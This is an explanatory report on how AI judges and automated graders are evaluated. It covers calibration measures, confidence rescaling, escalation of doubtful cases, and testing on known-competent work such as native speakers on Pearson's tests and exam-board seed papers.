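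But the doctors did about as well as some leading models of the time. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, lists scores of 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 36.1 for Grok 4.2. GPT-5.4, the model behind ChatGPT for Clinicians, scored 48.1 by itself. The same model gained 11 points from a different set-up, so a 15-point gap between doctors and software need not mean a large gap in medical knowledge.

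There is less evidence that the AI judge was unfair. On the original benchmark, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another, and deciding whether an answer meets a specific criterion depends less on taste than choosing the better of two texts. But average agreement can hide a bias against one kind of writing, as with reward models and dialect. OpenAI also built the benchmark, supplied the judge and tested its own models.

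The format therefore probably explains a good part of the doctors' low scores in 2025, though nobody has shown how much. Researchers could test this by having an editor expand the doctors' answers without adding medical content, then scoring them again. They could also count how many points the doctors lost for unsafe or incorrect advice and how many for omissions. Specialists could also compare the doctors' answers with the models' without knowing who wrote them or seeing the criteria. Their preferences would show whether the low scores were false rejections or the benchmark had correctly ranked the models' advice higher.

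## AI judges that are surer than they are accurate

Nobody can re-mark every verdict an AI judge gives, so people need a way to choose which ones to check. Many AI judges can attach a confidence to each verdict, an estimate of the probability that it is right. A developer can accept the high-confidence verdicts and have a person review the rest, as Texas does with essays its engine scores with low confidence. But this corrects unfair verdicts on good work only if the judge's mistakes tend to have low confidence.

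A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. It is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy. Suppose a judge gives 200 verdicts, each with 95% confidence, and 160 are right. Its accuracy is 80%, so it is overconfident by 15 percentage points, and it makes 40 errors where its stated confidence implies 10.

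### How researchers measure the gap

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gap over all levels of confidence. Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose the same judge gives another 100 verdicts with 60% confidence, and 75 of them are right. The gap is 15 points in both bins, so the ECE is 15 points. But the judge is underconfident in the second bin, and the formula ignores the direction of the gap. Over all 300 verdicts, average confidence is 83% and accuracy is 78%, so the judge is overconfident by only 5 points.

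A low ECE doesn't mean a judge's confidence is useful. A judge that gives 80% confidence for every verdict and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the errors. ECE can also hide poor accuracy on one group of essays. If a judge gives 1,000 verdicts with 90% confidence and is right about 875 of 950 ordinary essays and 25 of 50 unusual ones, it is right 900 times in total. Its ECE is zero, even though half its verdicts on unusual essays are wrong. With more unusual essays in the test, the same judge would look overconfident. Matta, Naphade and Zou list this dependence on the test cases among the reasons calibration alone is not enough in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*.

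The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The 200 verdicts with 95% confidence score 0.18. If the judge had given them all 80%, matching its accuracy, they would score 0.16. If it had given 95% to the 160 right verdicts and 50% to the 40 wrong ones, they would score 0.05. The score therefore improves when confidence separates right from wrong verdicts, but it also depends on calibration and accuracy. A judge that always gives 100% and is right 95% of the time also scores 0.05, which is better than the calibrated judge's 0.16, even though its confidence is too high and never varies.

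The most relevant measure for deciding which verdicts to check is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 1 means that confidence separates correct verdicts from incorrect ones perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

### Where a judge's confidence comes from

The simplest way to measure a judge's confidence is to ask for a percentage along with its verdict. This works with any model, but ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConfidenceBench* that the number may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

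Another method uses the probabilities a model computes before it writes each token (a word or part of a word). Developers can convert the model's internal scores for the verdicts "A" and "B" into a probability with the same formula they use for a reward model's scores. Many companies don't let customers see these internal scores.

Developers can also estimate a judge's confidence by running it several times and counting how often it gives the same verdict, so nine matching verdicts out of ten count as 90% confidence. This measures only consistency, so a judge that makes the same mistake every time scores 100%.

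### Fourteen judges on JudgeBench

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested all three methods in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, first released in August 2025. They had 14 models judge JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The table shows some of the results, with ECE in percentage points and accuracy from the runs in which the models were asked for a percentage.

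| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated percentage | ECE, ten repeated runs | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 | 35 | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 35 | 34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 47 | 54 | 54 |
| Mistral Nemo | 20% | 74 | 69 | 65 |

Most of the gap between the judges' confidence and their accuracy was overconfidence, and the less accurate judges were generally the most overconfident. No method was best for every model. Repeated runs helped DeepSeek-R1 but almost doubled the gap for Claude Sonnet 4.

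The size of the gaps is doubtful, because Mistral Nemo got only 20% of these pairs right, while guessing would get 50%. This suggests that the scoring counted something besides a wrong choice as an error, perhaps an unusable reply or a verdict that changed when the two answers swapped places. Any such rule lowers accuracy and widens the gap. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same 350 pairs, reported an accuracy of 72% and an ECE of 14 points for GPT-4.1, about half the earlier gap. It used a different prompt, which may also have contributed to the smaller gap.

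Tian and colleagues also proposed a new measure, the TH-Score, for people who want to keep only the most reliable verdicts. It uses only verdicts with a confidence within 10 points of either end of the scale:

TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage of verdicts in that range

For GPT-4.1, 38% of the verdicts were in this range and 83.5% of those were right. The formula gives 0.397 × 38, or about 15.1. The published score is half that, 7.55, so the calculation must have included a factor missing from the printed formula. The missing factor doesn't affect comparisons between models. More importantly, the TH-Score doesn't measure the gap between a judge's confidence and its accuracy. A judge that is right 83% of the time gets the same score whether its confidence is 91% or 99%. As printed, the formula also rewards a judge for being right when its confidence is below 10%.

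### What combining the judges gained

A majority vote was right on 80% of the pairs, with an ECE of 11 points, slightly better than any single judge that gave its confidence as a percentage. Tian and colleagues then had one model, the "fuser", read the other models' verdicts, confidences and explanations before deciding. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy rose to 86% and the ECE fell to 6 points. It overruled the majority 46 times and was right in 34 of those cases.

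The result depended heavily on the fuser. GPT-4o overruled the majority 118 times, was wrong in 112 of those, and ended at 50%. The paper's largest reported gain, 47 points for Mistral Nemo, took it from 20% to 67%, still well below the simple vote. Qwen3-235B stands out partly because it was the best of 12 fusers on the same 350 pairs, so it will probably do somewhat worse on new pairs.

Adding judges improves accuracy only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a formula for majority votes among judges whose verdicts are correlated. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time would be right 90% of the time by majority vote if their verdicts were independent, but by the formula only 82% of the time if the correlation between their verdicts were 0.5.

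### Newer judges

On JudgeBench, the gap between judges' confidence and their accuracy has narrowed a great deal. Li and colleagues asked each judge for the probability of each of the two possible verdicts and took the higher probability as its confidence.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 14 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 14 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 7 | 0.63 |
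| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 6 | 0.77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 2 | 0.91 |

Part of the improvement follows from higher accuracy, since a judge that is right 93% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 7 points on average. Measured by AUROC, Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence has hardly become more informative. Its ECE is half that of GPT-4.1, but it made 68% of its errors on JudgeBench with at least 90% confidence, compared with 25% for GPT-6.

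Errors in the answer key can make a judge look overconfident. On 240 short factual answers from the HaluEval collection, GPT-6 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 12 points. People then rechecked the answers on which GPT-6 or another judge had disagreed with the key. They changed 28 labels, and GPT-6's ECE fell to 1 point. They rechecked only a few of the answers on which both judges had agreed with the key, so the correction probably favours the judges somewhat, but most of the original 12 points clearly came from errors in the key.

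The gap between confidence and accuracy was still very large on longer text without a reference to check it against. GPT-5.4 judged whether each of 200 general responses contained false information, and half of them did according to human annotators. It agreed with the annotators on 56%, with an average confidence of 96%. Its AUROC was 0.51, so its confidence was useless for finding the errors. Some of these annotations may be wrong too, but bad labels alone are unlikely to explain a 40-point gap.

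Two other studies from 2026 mainly tested models' confidence in their own answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Successive versions of Claude Opus improved from 0.191 to 0.149 and then 0.103. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's older models in the study. Somebody who guessed every answer and gave a confidence of 25% would have scored 0.19. Five of the models did worse, although all five answered more than half the questions correctly.

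In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. They were most overconfident on hard questions and somewhat underconfident on easy ones, a pattern also found in people. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and stated the chance that the guess was right to within a year. The average stated chance was 34%, but the chance is below 10% according to official life tables. Models trained to reason before answering were much better calibrated on these questions than the others, which may help explain why newer judges do better.

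In one part of that study, which resembles grading, the models saw answers from HaluEval, about half of them false, and stated how likely each was to be correct. They were overconfident here too, which in this task means they rated answers as more likely to be correct than they were. This is evidence that they tend to accept wrong answers, not that they tend to reject right ones.

### Rescaling confidence on labelled examples

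If an AI judge is typically right only 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, a developer can correct the reported confidence. The developer has the judge grade examples with known answers, fits a formula that converts its reported confidence into a realistic estimate of its accuracy, and applies the formula to new verdicts.

The simplest formula, temperature scaling, has one adjustable number, T. It converts the confidence p to log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), divides z by T, and converts the result back to a probability. With T = 2.12, a confidence of 95% (z = 2.94) becomes 80% (z = 1.39), and a confidence of 70% becomes 60%. Platt scaling multiplies z by one number and adds another, so it can also shift all the confidences up or down.

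Temperature scaling doesn't change any verdicts or their order by confidence, so a wrong verdict that ranked above a right one still does. A school can therefore use the rescaled confidences to estimate how many errors to expect, but not to identify which students they affect.

The correction also assumes that confidence and accuracy are related in the same way in new cases as in the labelled ones. Li and colleagues fitted temperatures for JEV, a commercial AI judge that returns a verdict and its probability but no explanation. The best temperature was 0.65 on one collection, which raises confidences, and 2.15 and 4.45 on two others, which lowers them. On new examples from the same collections, the correction helped on one and made things slightly worse on two. Each fit had used only 32 to 64 labelled verdicts, which can be too few even when the new examples come from the same collection.

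### Does a rescaling carry over to another task?

Afrin and Shihab tested this directly in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (September 2026), using 13 judges and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, code, summaries and reading questions. A small language model answered 40 questions of each kind, and each judge stated the probability that each answer was correct. For each judge, the researchers fitted a correction on each kind of task and applied it to every other kind. They repeated this for eight of the judges with answers from a second model, for a total of 1,176 transfers.

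The main results come from 448 transfers with eight small judges. The table shows how often the correction worsened the Brier score on the new task.

| Labelled examples from | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| One other task | 13% | 34% |
| The new task (16 examples) | 9% | 12% |

The paper's abstract compares the 34% with the 9%, but those figures come from different methods. When both corrections used temperature scaling, one borrowed from another task did almost as well as one fitted on the new task. This is probably because the judges were overconfident nearly everywhere, so lowering extreme confidences helped on most tasks. Platt scaling also adjusts for how common correct answers were in the old task, and that rate may be different in the new one. Each result is based on only 24 test answers, so some of the harm must be due to chance.

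The small judges were also so badly calibrated that they were easy to improve. Their average Brier score was 0.41, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Four larger judges started at 0.30, and a borrowed Platt correction made them worse in 55% of transfers. A borrowed correction also made Claude Sonnet 4.5 worse on average, while one fitted on 16 examples from the new task improved it on average and never made it worse. The Sonnet result comes from only one judge and 56 transfers, but it suggests that borrowed corrections become riskier as judges improve.

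The researchers show that developers can miss a bad transfer if they compare only the judge's overall results on the two tasks, such as the share of correct answers in each. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half a 75% chance. On one task these figures are accurate. On another they are reversed, so that 75% of the low-rated answers are correct and only 25% of the high-rated ones are. In both tasks, half of all answers are correct and the judge's average estimate is 50%, so the comparison shows no difference.

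In the experiments, the difference in the share of correct answers predicted harm only weakly, with a correlation of 0.25 for Platt scaling and 0.09 with answers from the second model. The researchers also devised a formal test for bad transfers, but it detected only 13% of them, even with 1,024 labelled examples from the new task. They conclude that developers should use new labels to refit the correction. They also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from it or some assumption about how it differs from the old one.

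### Intervals and error limits with a guarantee

Conformal methods give a range of marks instead of a corrected confidence. Suppose a university has an AI judge mark 99 essays that already have trusted marks. It calculates how far each AI mark is from the trusted one and sorts these distances from smallest to largest. If the 90th distance is 12 marks, it reports each new AI mark as a range, 12 marks either side. The range will include the trusted mark at least 90% of the time, however good or bad the judge is. Sheng and colleagues built such ranges for AI judges' ratings in 2025, according to Afrin and Shihab.

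The guarantee holds only if the new essays are like a random draw from the same source as the 99. It may fail if the university changes the question or admits students with different backgrounds. The range can also be too wide to show which degree band an essay belongs in. An AI mark of 62 becomes a range of 50 to 74, which covers three bands.

The 90% is also an average over all essays. If 5% of the essays are unusual and the range misses the trusted mark for all of them, the guarantee still holds as long as the range includes it for about 95% of the others.

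*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies a related idea to right-or-wrong verdicts. The judge gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise the system searches the web for evidence and the judge tries again. If the judge is still uncertain, a person decides. The method uses labelled examples to set the threshold so that, with high probability, the error rate among the judge's own verdicts stays below a chosen limit.

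This also requires the labelled examples to come from the same source as the new cases. The limit applies to all errors together, so at 5%, a judge that gives 1,000 verdicts may make about 50 errors, all of which could be false rejections. To protect competent people, a developer would need a separate limit on rejections of good work, and enough labelled good work to set it.

### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

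People are slow and expensive, so Li and colleagues passed doubtful cases to a stronger AI judge, GPT-6, instead. JEV, which costs less than 1% as much, first judged each pair of answers in both orders, and they averaged the two probabilities. If the average was at least 90%, they kept JEV's verdict. Otherwise, GPT-6 decided without seeing it.

On 1,610 pairs not used to choose the threshold, 31.5% went to GPT-6, including 85% of those that JEV had got wrong. The combination was right on 93.4% of pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. It could beat GPT-6 because JEV was often right where GPT-6 was wrong.

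Having a judge compare two answers in both orders is a useful check, because the order doesn't change which answer is better. In about half of the cases where swapping the answers changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdict, its original confidence had been at least 90%. Averaging its probabilities over both orders raised its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91. JEV and GPT-6 almost never changed a confident verdict.

Setting the threshold requires labelled examples from the same kind of work. In another version, GPT-5.6 was the stronger judge, and the best threshold was 70% on 96 labelled pairs, only 32 of which came from JudgeBench. On new pairs, the combination did slightly better than GPT-5.6 alone on the easier material but scored almost 5 points lower on JudgeBench, because JEV kept too many cases that it couldn't judge.

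A small sample can also make a threshold look safer than it is. In simulations, thresholds that lowered accuracy by at most 2 points on the sample lowered it by more than that on other pairs 40–50% of the time. With roughly 100 labels, requiring a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within 2 points reduced this failure rate to about 5%.

The researchers then tested that stricter rule live on two new sets of difficult questions, using 100 labelled pairs from each. It gave thresholds of 95% and 99% and sent 74% of the remaining 570 pairs to GPT-6. The combination matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, while JEV alone reached 76.1%. The saving fell to about a quarter of the cost, which is reasonable given that the cheap judge was weak on this material.

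Escalating a case to a second judge works only if the first judge is unsure when it is wrong and the second is right in those cases. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors and made the same error on the other 15. A human second judge must meet the same condition, and a tired examiner with a few minutes per essay may not do better than the software.

### Good work that a judge confidently rejects

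Competent but unusual work is the hardest case for all these remedies, because a judge bases its confidence and its verdict on the same reading of the answer. If a plain style or an unfamiliar structure makes a good essay look weak, it may look clearly weak rather than borderline, so the judge gives it a low mark with high confidence.

Suppose an AI judge marks 1,000 good essays, 50 of them unusual. A person reviews every failing mark the judge gave with less than 90% confidence and corrects the mistakes. These numbers are invented.

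| | Ordinary good essays | Unusual good essays |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 950 | 50 |
| Wrongly failed by the judge | 40 (4%) | 20 (40%) |
| Confidence below 90%, so a person corrects them | 32 | 4 |
| Still failed | 8 (0.8%) | 16 (32%) |

The review removes 36 of the 60 false rejections, but it helps ordinary essays proportionally more than unusual ones. Unusual essays were about 10 times as likely as ordinary ones to be wrongly rejected before the review, and are 38 times as likely afterwards. The drop in the total could therefore be mistaken for an improvement in fairness.

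Some evidence of this effect comes from RM-Bench, a set of prompts with a better and a worse answer, each written in a concise, a detailed and a formatted style. Li and colleagues found that when JEV was at least 90% confident, it was wrong 1.5% of the time if the better answer was more elaborate, 3.0% if both answers had the same style, and 7.9% if the better answer was plainer. A plain style can therefore make JEV confidently reject a better answer. GPT-6 was much less affected, with rates of 3.9%, 3.6% and 4.9% when it judged each order separately. This is only indirect evidence about people with an original style, because a plain answer is not necessarily unusual and these were not exam essays.

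Raising the confidence threshold can help. Among pairs where the better answer was plainer, JEV made only 5 errors in the 354 it kept at a 99% threshold, but the other 76% went to GPT-6. On the longer responses without a reference, no threshold would have helped, because JEV's wrong verdicts were as likely to have high confidence as its correct ones.

A stronger AI judge may also miss the first judge's mistakes if the two share the same preferences, as the models that marked the psychology essays seemed to. To find confident mistakes, people need to check a random sample of confident rejections. If 5% of these rejections are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake, but the person checking will notice it only if they can recognise good work in an unfamiliar form.

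## Testing a grader on work of known quality

A known-competence set is a collection of people or pieces of work that testers have confirmed are good without using the grader. Testers submit the set so that it looks like ordinary submissions and count the failing scores, instead of searching the grader's rejections for good work. Every failing score is a false rejection, because everyone in the set is competent. The share of the set that fails shows how often the grader fails competent people, but not how often its failing scores are wrong.

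### How native speakers score on Pearson's tests

Pearson has tested its speech software on native speakers for years, mainly to show that they score higher than learners. The clearest figures are for Versant, a short speaking test that employers and colleges use. Candidates repeat sentences, retell short stories and answer simple questions, such as what frozen water is called.

In *Computer Estimation of Spoken Language Skills*, Bernstein, Todic and colleagues reported scores for 377 native speakers on PhonePass, the test that became Versant. Pearson's *Versant English Test* (2022) covers a later group of 775, and Pearson (2024) covers 26 people who took a newer test in the same family.

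| Test | Native speakers | Where they came from | Overall scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhonePass | 377 | US | 78% got the top score of 8, and 2% scored below 7 |
| Versant English Test | 775 | About two-thirds US, one-third UK | Fewer than 5% scored below 68 on a scale from 20 to 80 |
| Versant Speaking and Listening Test | 26 | UK, North America, Australia, South Asia, Southeast Asia and elsewhere | The average was 87.5 out of 90, and nobody scored below 70 |

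Only 5% of the 603 learners in the 2022 report scored above 68, so Pearson is right that the scores separate the two groups well. But a pass mark of 68 could still fail up to 38 of the 775 native speakers, or almost one in 20. That false rejection rate may be acceptable for placing students in classes, but it would be high for a visa.

The 2024 results look better, but how good they look depends on the threshold. Together, the 26 speakers fell about 66 points short of perfect scores. At most five of them can have scored below 79, the speaking score Louise Kennedy needed, because each would have fallen more than 11 points short. Australia's current speaking threshold of 88 is higher than the group's average. The comparison is rough because Versant is a different test from the one Australia uses.

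Pearson also included native speakers when it tried out the PTE Academic, the test Kennedy took. Zheng and De Jong compare 198 of them with 5,507 non-native speakers in a 2008 field test. They report standardised scores, on which the non-native average is close to 0 and the standard deviation close to 1. The last column below is an estimate that assumes the scores are normally distributed.

| Skill | Native average | Native standard deviation | Native speakers below the non-native average |
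|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 0.81 | 1.26 | 25% |
| Reading | 0.79 | 0.85 | 17% |
| Listening | 1.07 | 0.97 | 13% |
| Writing | 1.13 | 0.71 | 5% |

It seems unlikely that a quarter of native speakers really spoke English less well than the average learner. Some may not have tried hard, since no visa or university place depended on the result, and others may have had trouble with the recording or the tasks. The software may not be to blame either, because people may have given some of these scores. Pearson used its field tests partly to collect the human ratings on which it trained the software. We can't work out from the standardised scores what share of native speakers scored below 65 or 79. Still, the wide spread supports Pearson's claim that native speakers vary a great deal on this test, and therefore the view that a high cut-off will exclude some of them.

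We can't learn much about particular accents from any of these groups. The 775 speakers came only from the US and the UK, so they didn't represent Irish accents like Kennedy's. The 26 came from at least six regions, which leaves about four people for each. Pearson reports that 18% of the original American group were African American, or about 68 people, but gives no separate scores for them.

Pearson also used native speakers to build the tests, which partly accounts for their good results. PhonePass kept only questions that at least 90% of a native group could answer correctly within six seconds. The software's lists of expected answers came partly from more than 370 native speakers, probably mostly the same people whose scores were later reported. In 2024 Pearson kept the participants' answers out of training, which makes that evaluation more independent. However, it chose the participants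 partly for the quality of their tests. This may have excluded native speakers with faint recordings, who were among the people the software was most likely to fail.

### How many people a set needs

A grader that passes 300 out of 300 competent speakers may still fail others. If its false rejection rate were 1%, the chance of it passing all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a 1% rate is plausible but much higher rates are not. As a rule of thumb, when no one fails, the highest plausible rate is 3 divided by the number of people tested.

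| Competent people tested, with no failures | Highest plausible false rejection rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 26 | 11% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |

If the grader fails three of the 300, the best estimate of its wrongful failure rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 2.9% (by Wilson's formula, a standard method for small percentages). Among a million competent candidates, it might wrongly fail between 3,000 and 29,000.

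As with dialect in tests of reward models, an overall rate can hide a serious problem with a small group, so each accent that matters needs its own sample. If the software passes all 150 competent speakers in a sample with a particular accent, that is good evidence that it wrongly fails no more than about 2% of such speakers. Comparing two accents takes more people. Testers would need about 370 competent speakers with each accent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false rejection rates of 2% and 6%.

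Recording the same people many times is a poor substitute for recording more people. Suppose 30 speakers each make ten recordings, and the software's errors on one person's recordings have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 recordings then provide about as much information as single recordings from 55 people. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) warns of a similar problem with AI judges, whose repeated verdicts on the same text are not independent.

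### Correcting an AI judge's pass rate

Work of known quality can also correct the overall result when an AI judge grades thousands of answers. This requires known-bad answers as well as known-good ones. The judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it rejects. The true pass rate is then:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

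Suppose a judge passes 60% of a model's answers, and that on work of known quality it passed 85% of the good answers and rejected 90% of the bad ones. The true share of good answers from the model is then (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.75, or about 67%.

We can check this with 1,000 answers. If 667 are good, the judge passes 567 of them and 33 of the 333 bad ones, which makes 600 passes. We can't use the formula to identify the 100 good answers the judge wrongly rejected, so it can correct a benchmark score or a school's average but not an individual student's mark.

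The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges and shows that the raw pass rate is too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. For the judge in the example, the errors cancel out when 40% of answers are good. Above 40%, its false rejections outnumber its false acceptances, so the better the model, the more the raw score understates it.

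### How precise the corrected rate is

The corrected rate is uncertain because testers have only estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues give a formula for its approximate variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/B + t² × a(1 − a)/A] / (a + b − 1)²

Here p is the observed pass rate on n answers, t is the corrected rate, a is the sensitivity measured on A good answers, and b is the specificity measured on B bad ones. If the judge grades 1,000 answers and testers use 100 known-good and 100 known-bad ones, the standard error of t is about 4 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 59% to 75%.

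Someone who ignored the judge's errors would report 60%, plus or minus 3 points, and miss the true value of 67%. Even grading an unlimited number of answers would shrink the corrected estimate's margin only from 8 points to 7, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 answers of known quality. Lee and colleagues also give a rule for how many of these 200 should be good and how many bad. Following it here would mean using about 130 good answers and 70 bad ones, which would narrow the margin by less than half a point.

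In Lee and colleagues' simulations, with 1,000 graded answers and 200 of known quality, intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never included the true rate, while about 95% of the corrected intervals did. They also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. GPT-4.1-mini acted as the judge, and they used a tenth of the human votes to measure its errors. The correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. For each model, at least 95% of the intervals included the win rate from the human votes, but they were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to distinguish models of similar quality.

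It may therefore be better to ignore the judge. In the worked example, having people mark 200 randomly chosen answers from the model would give a margin of about 6.5 points, compared with 8 points if the 200 labels were used to correct the judge. Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate an AI judge must be to be worth using, assuming it can grade unlimited answers for free. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must reach about 85% when half the answers are good, and about 93% when nine in ten are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

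### When the correction makes things worse

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers as on the known ones. When that assumption fails, the correction can make the estimate worse, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen. After a correction that used one set of error rates for both models, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49.

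The correction enlarged the error because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity called Youden's J. When two models share the same error rates, the corrected gap between them is the raw gap divided by J. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers, which turns a raw gap of 12.7 points into about 33. For Gemma's answers J was only 0.09, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false lead, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

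A similar error could affect groups of students. Suppose one group writes in standard English and another in a different dialect, and 80% of the essays in each group are good. A judge rejects 90% of bad essays in both groups, but passes 95% of good essays in standard English and only 80% of good essays in the other dialect. The raw pass rates are 78% and 66%. If a university corrects both rates using the judge's error rates on standard English, they become 80% and 66%. The correction widens the false gap from 12 points to 14, and the dialect group's rate now appears to have been corrected for the judge's errors.

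Fiedler recommends measuring sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with uncertainty intervals, before relying on a correction. Measuring each model separately removes much of the saving from reusing a set. The same recommendation applies to groups of people, which is another reason to sample each accent or dialect separately.

Prediction-powered inference is an alternative when people can mark a random sample of the actual answers. Suppose people pass 68% of the sample, while the judge passes 62% of that sample but 60% of all answers. The sample seems slightly better than the rest, so the method adjusts the human figure downwards. With full weight on the judge, the estimate is 68 + (60 − 62) = 66%. In practice, the method gives less weight to a poor judge. On the biology questions, the method correctly put Gemma ahead, but estimated its lead at 15 points instead of 5. Fiedler reports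 that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that this method also makes better use of the labels than the older formula.

However, the older formula suits known-competence sets better, because testers choose the mix of good and bad work in them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared the formula with a method that converts a judge's scores into estimates of quality. The older formula's average bias stayed below 0.7 points as the share of good answers in the labelled set changed. The other method was off by 14 points when that share was 30% or 70%, though it was much more precise when the labelled set had the same mix as the test.

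### Choosing the people and the work

Native speakers may fail a language test because they don't know the tasks. Pearson blames lack of preparation when fluent speakers do badly. Practice made no difference on Versant, where 140 adult learners took three versions in one session and averaged 44.5, 45.0 and 44.7. It may matter more on the PTE, which includes graphs and lectures. Testers could check by giving a randomly chosen half of the native speakers a practice test first. If both halves failed equally often, lack of practice would be an unlikely cause.

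Wrong labels can also inflate the measured rate of false rejections. In the example at the start, a grader failed 19 of 950 competent people and 45 of 50 who were not competent. If testers believed that all 1,000 were competent, they would count all 64 failures as false rejections and report a rate of 6.4% instead of 2%. Experts should recheck every failure. They should see the failures mixed with passes and without the scores, because otherwise the grader's verdict may influence theirs.

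Labels can also hide errors, because good essays that both the labellers and the grader undervalue never enter the set. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), known human error rates allow a correction only if the human and the judge make their mistakes independently, which they don't if they share a prejudice. A strong set therefore includes work whose quality doesn't depend on readers' taste, such as checked proofs, or essays that readers with very different preferences agree are good.

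A grader looks more accurate when most of the answers it is tested on are obvious cases. Suppose it passes 98% of clearly excellent answers but only 80% of good answers close to the pass mark. If nine in ten good answers in the test set are clearly excellent, it will wrongly reject about 4% of the good answers. If only half of the good answers in real use are that clear, it will reject 11%. Pearson addressed a related problem in its 2022 report by leaving seven native speakers out of its comparison with human scores so that they wouldn't inflate the correlation. The 2024 comparison included all 26 native speakers.

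A set also loses value if the grader has learned from it. A language model has almost certainly read the Gettysburg Address and much praise of it, so a high mark for the speech would be little evidence of how the model would treat an unknown writer. Even a private set loses value if a developer keeps adjusting the grader until it passes. Testers can reduce these risks by using unpublished work, keeping it from the developer and replacing it regularly. When an answer key may be wrong, as with the physics problems that AI solved better than the experts, testers also need to recheck the set as the models improve.

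### Papers that exam boards have already marked

Exam boards monitor human markers in a similar way. Senior examiners agree on marks for some papers in advance, and the board mixes these papers, often called seeds, into the work each marker sees on screen. Markers can't tell which papers are seeds. If their marks differ from the agreed ones by more than a set tolerance, a supervisor can step in, and the board can stop the marker and have the affected papers marked again.

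Software is easier to test than people are. If one in 20 papers is a seed, someone who marks 400 papers sees only 20 seeds. A marker who makes no serious errors on those 20 could still be making them on up to 14% of papers. A scoring engine marks everyone's work, so 300 seeds can all be used to test the engine that will score a million essays. Human markers also tire and their standards drift, so each of them needs new seeds throughout the marking period. An unchanged engine will usually give the same seeds the same scores, but retesting becomes useful whenever a developer retrains or updates it, as the contractor in Texas did.

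Seeds can also catch faults outside the scoring model if they pass through the whole system along with ordinary papers. If 1% of the 750,000 essays in Massachusetts had been seeds and the fault there had affected essays at random, about 14 seeds would have received a wrong score. A seed with an agreed score of 6 that came back with a 0 would have been hard to dismiss as a difference of opinion.

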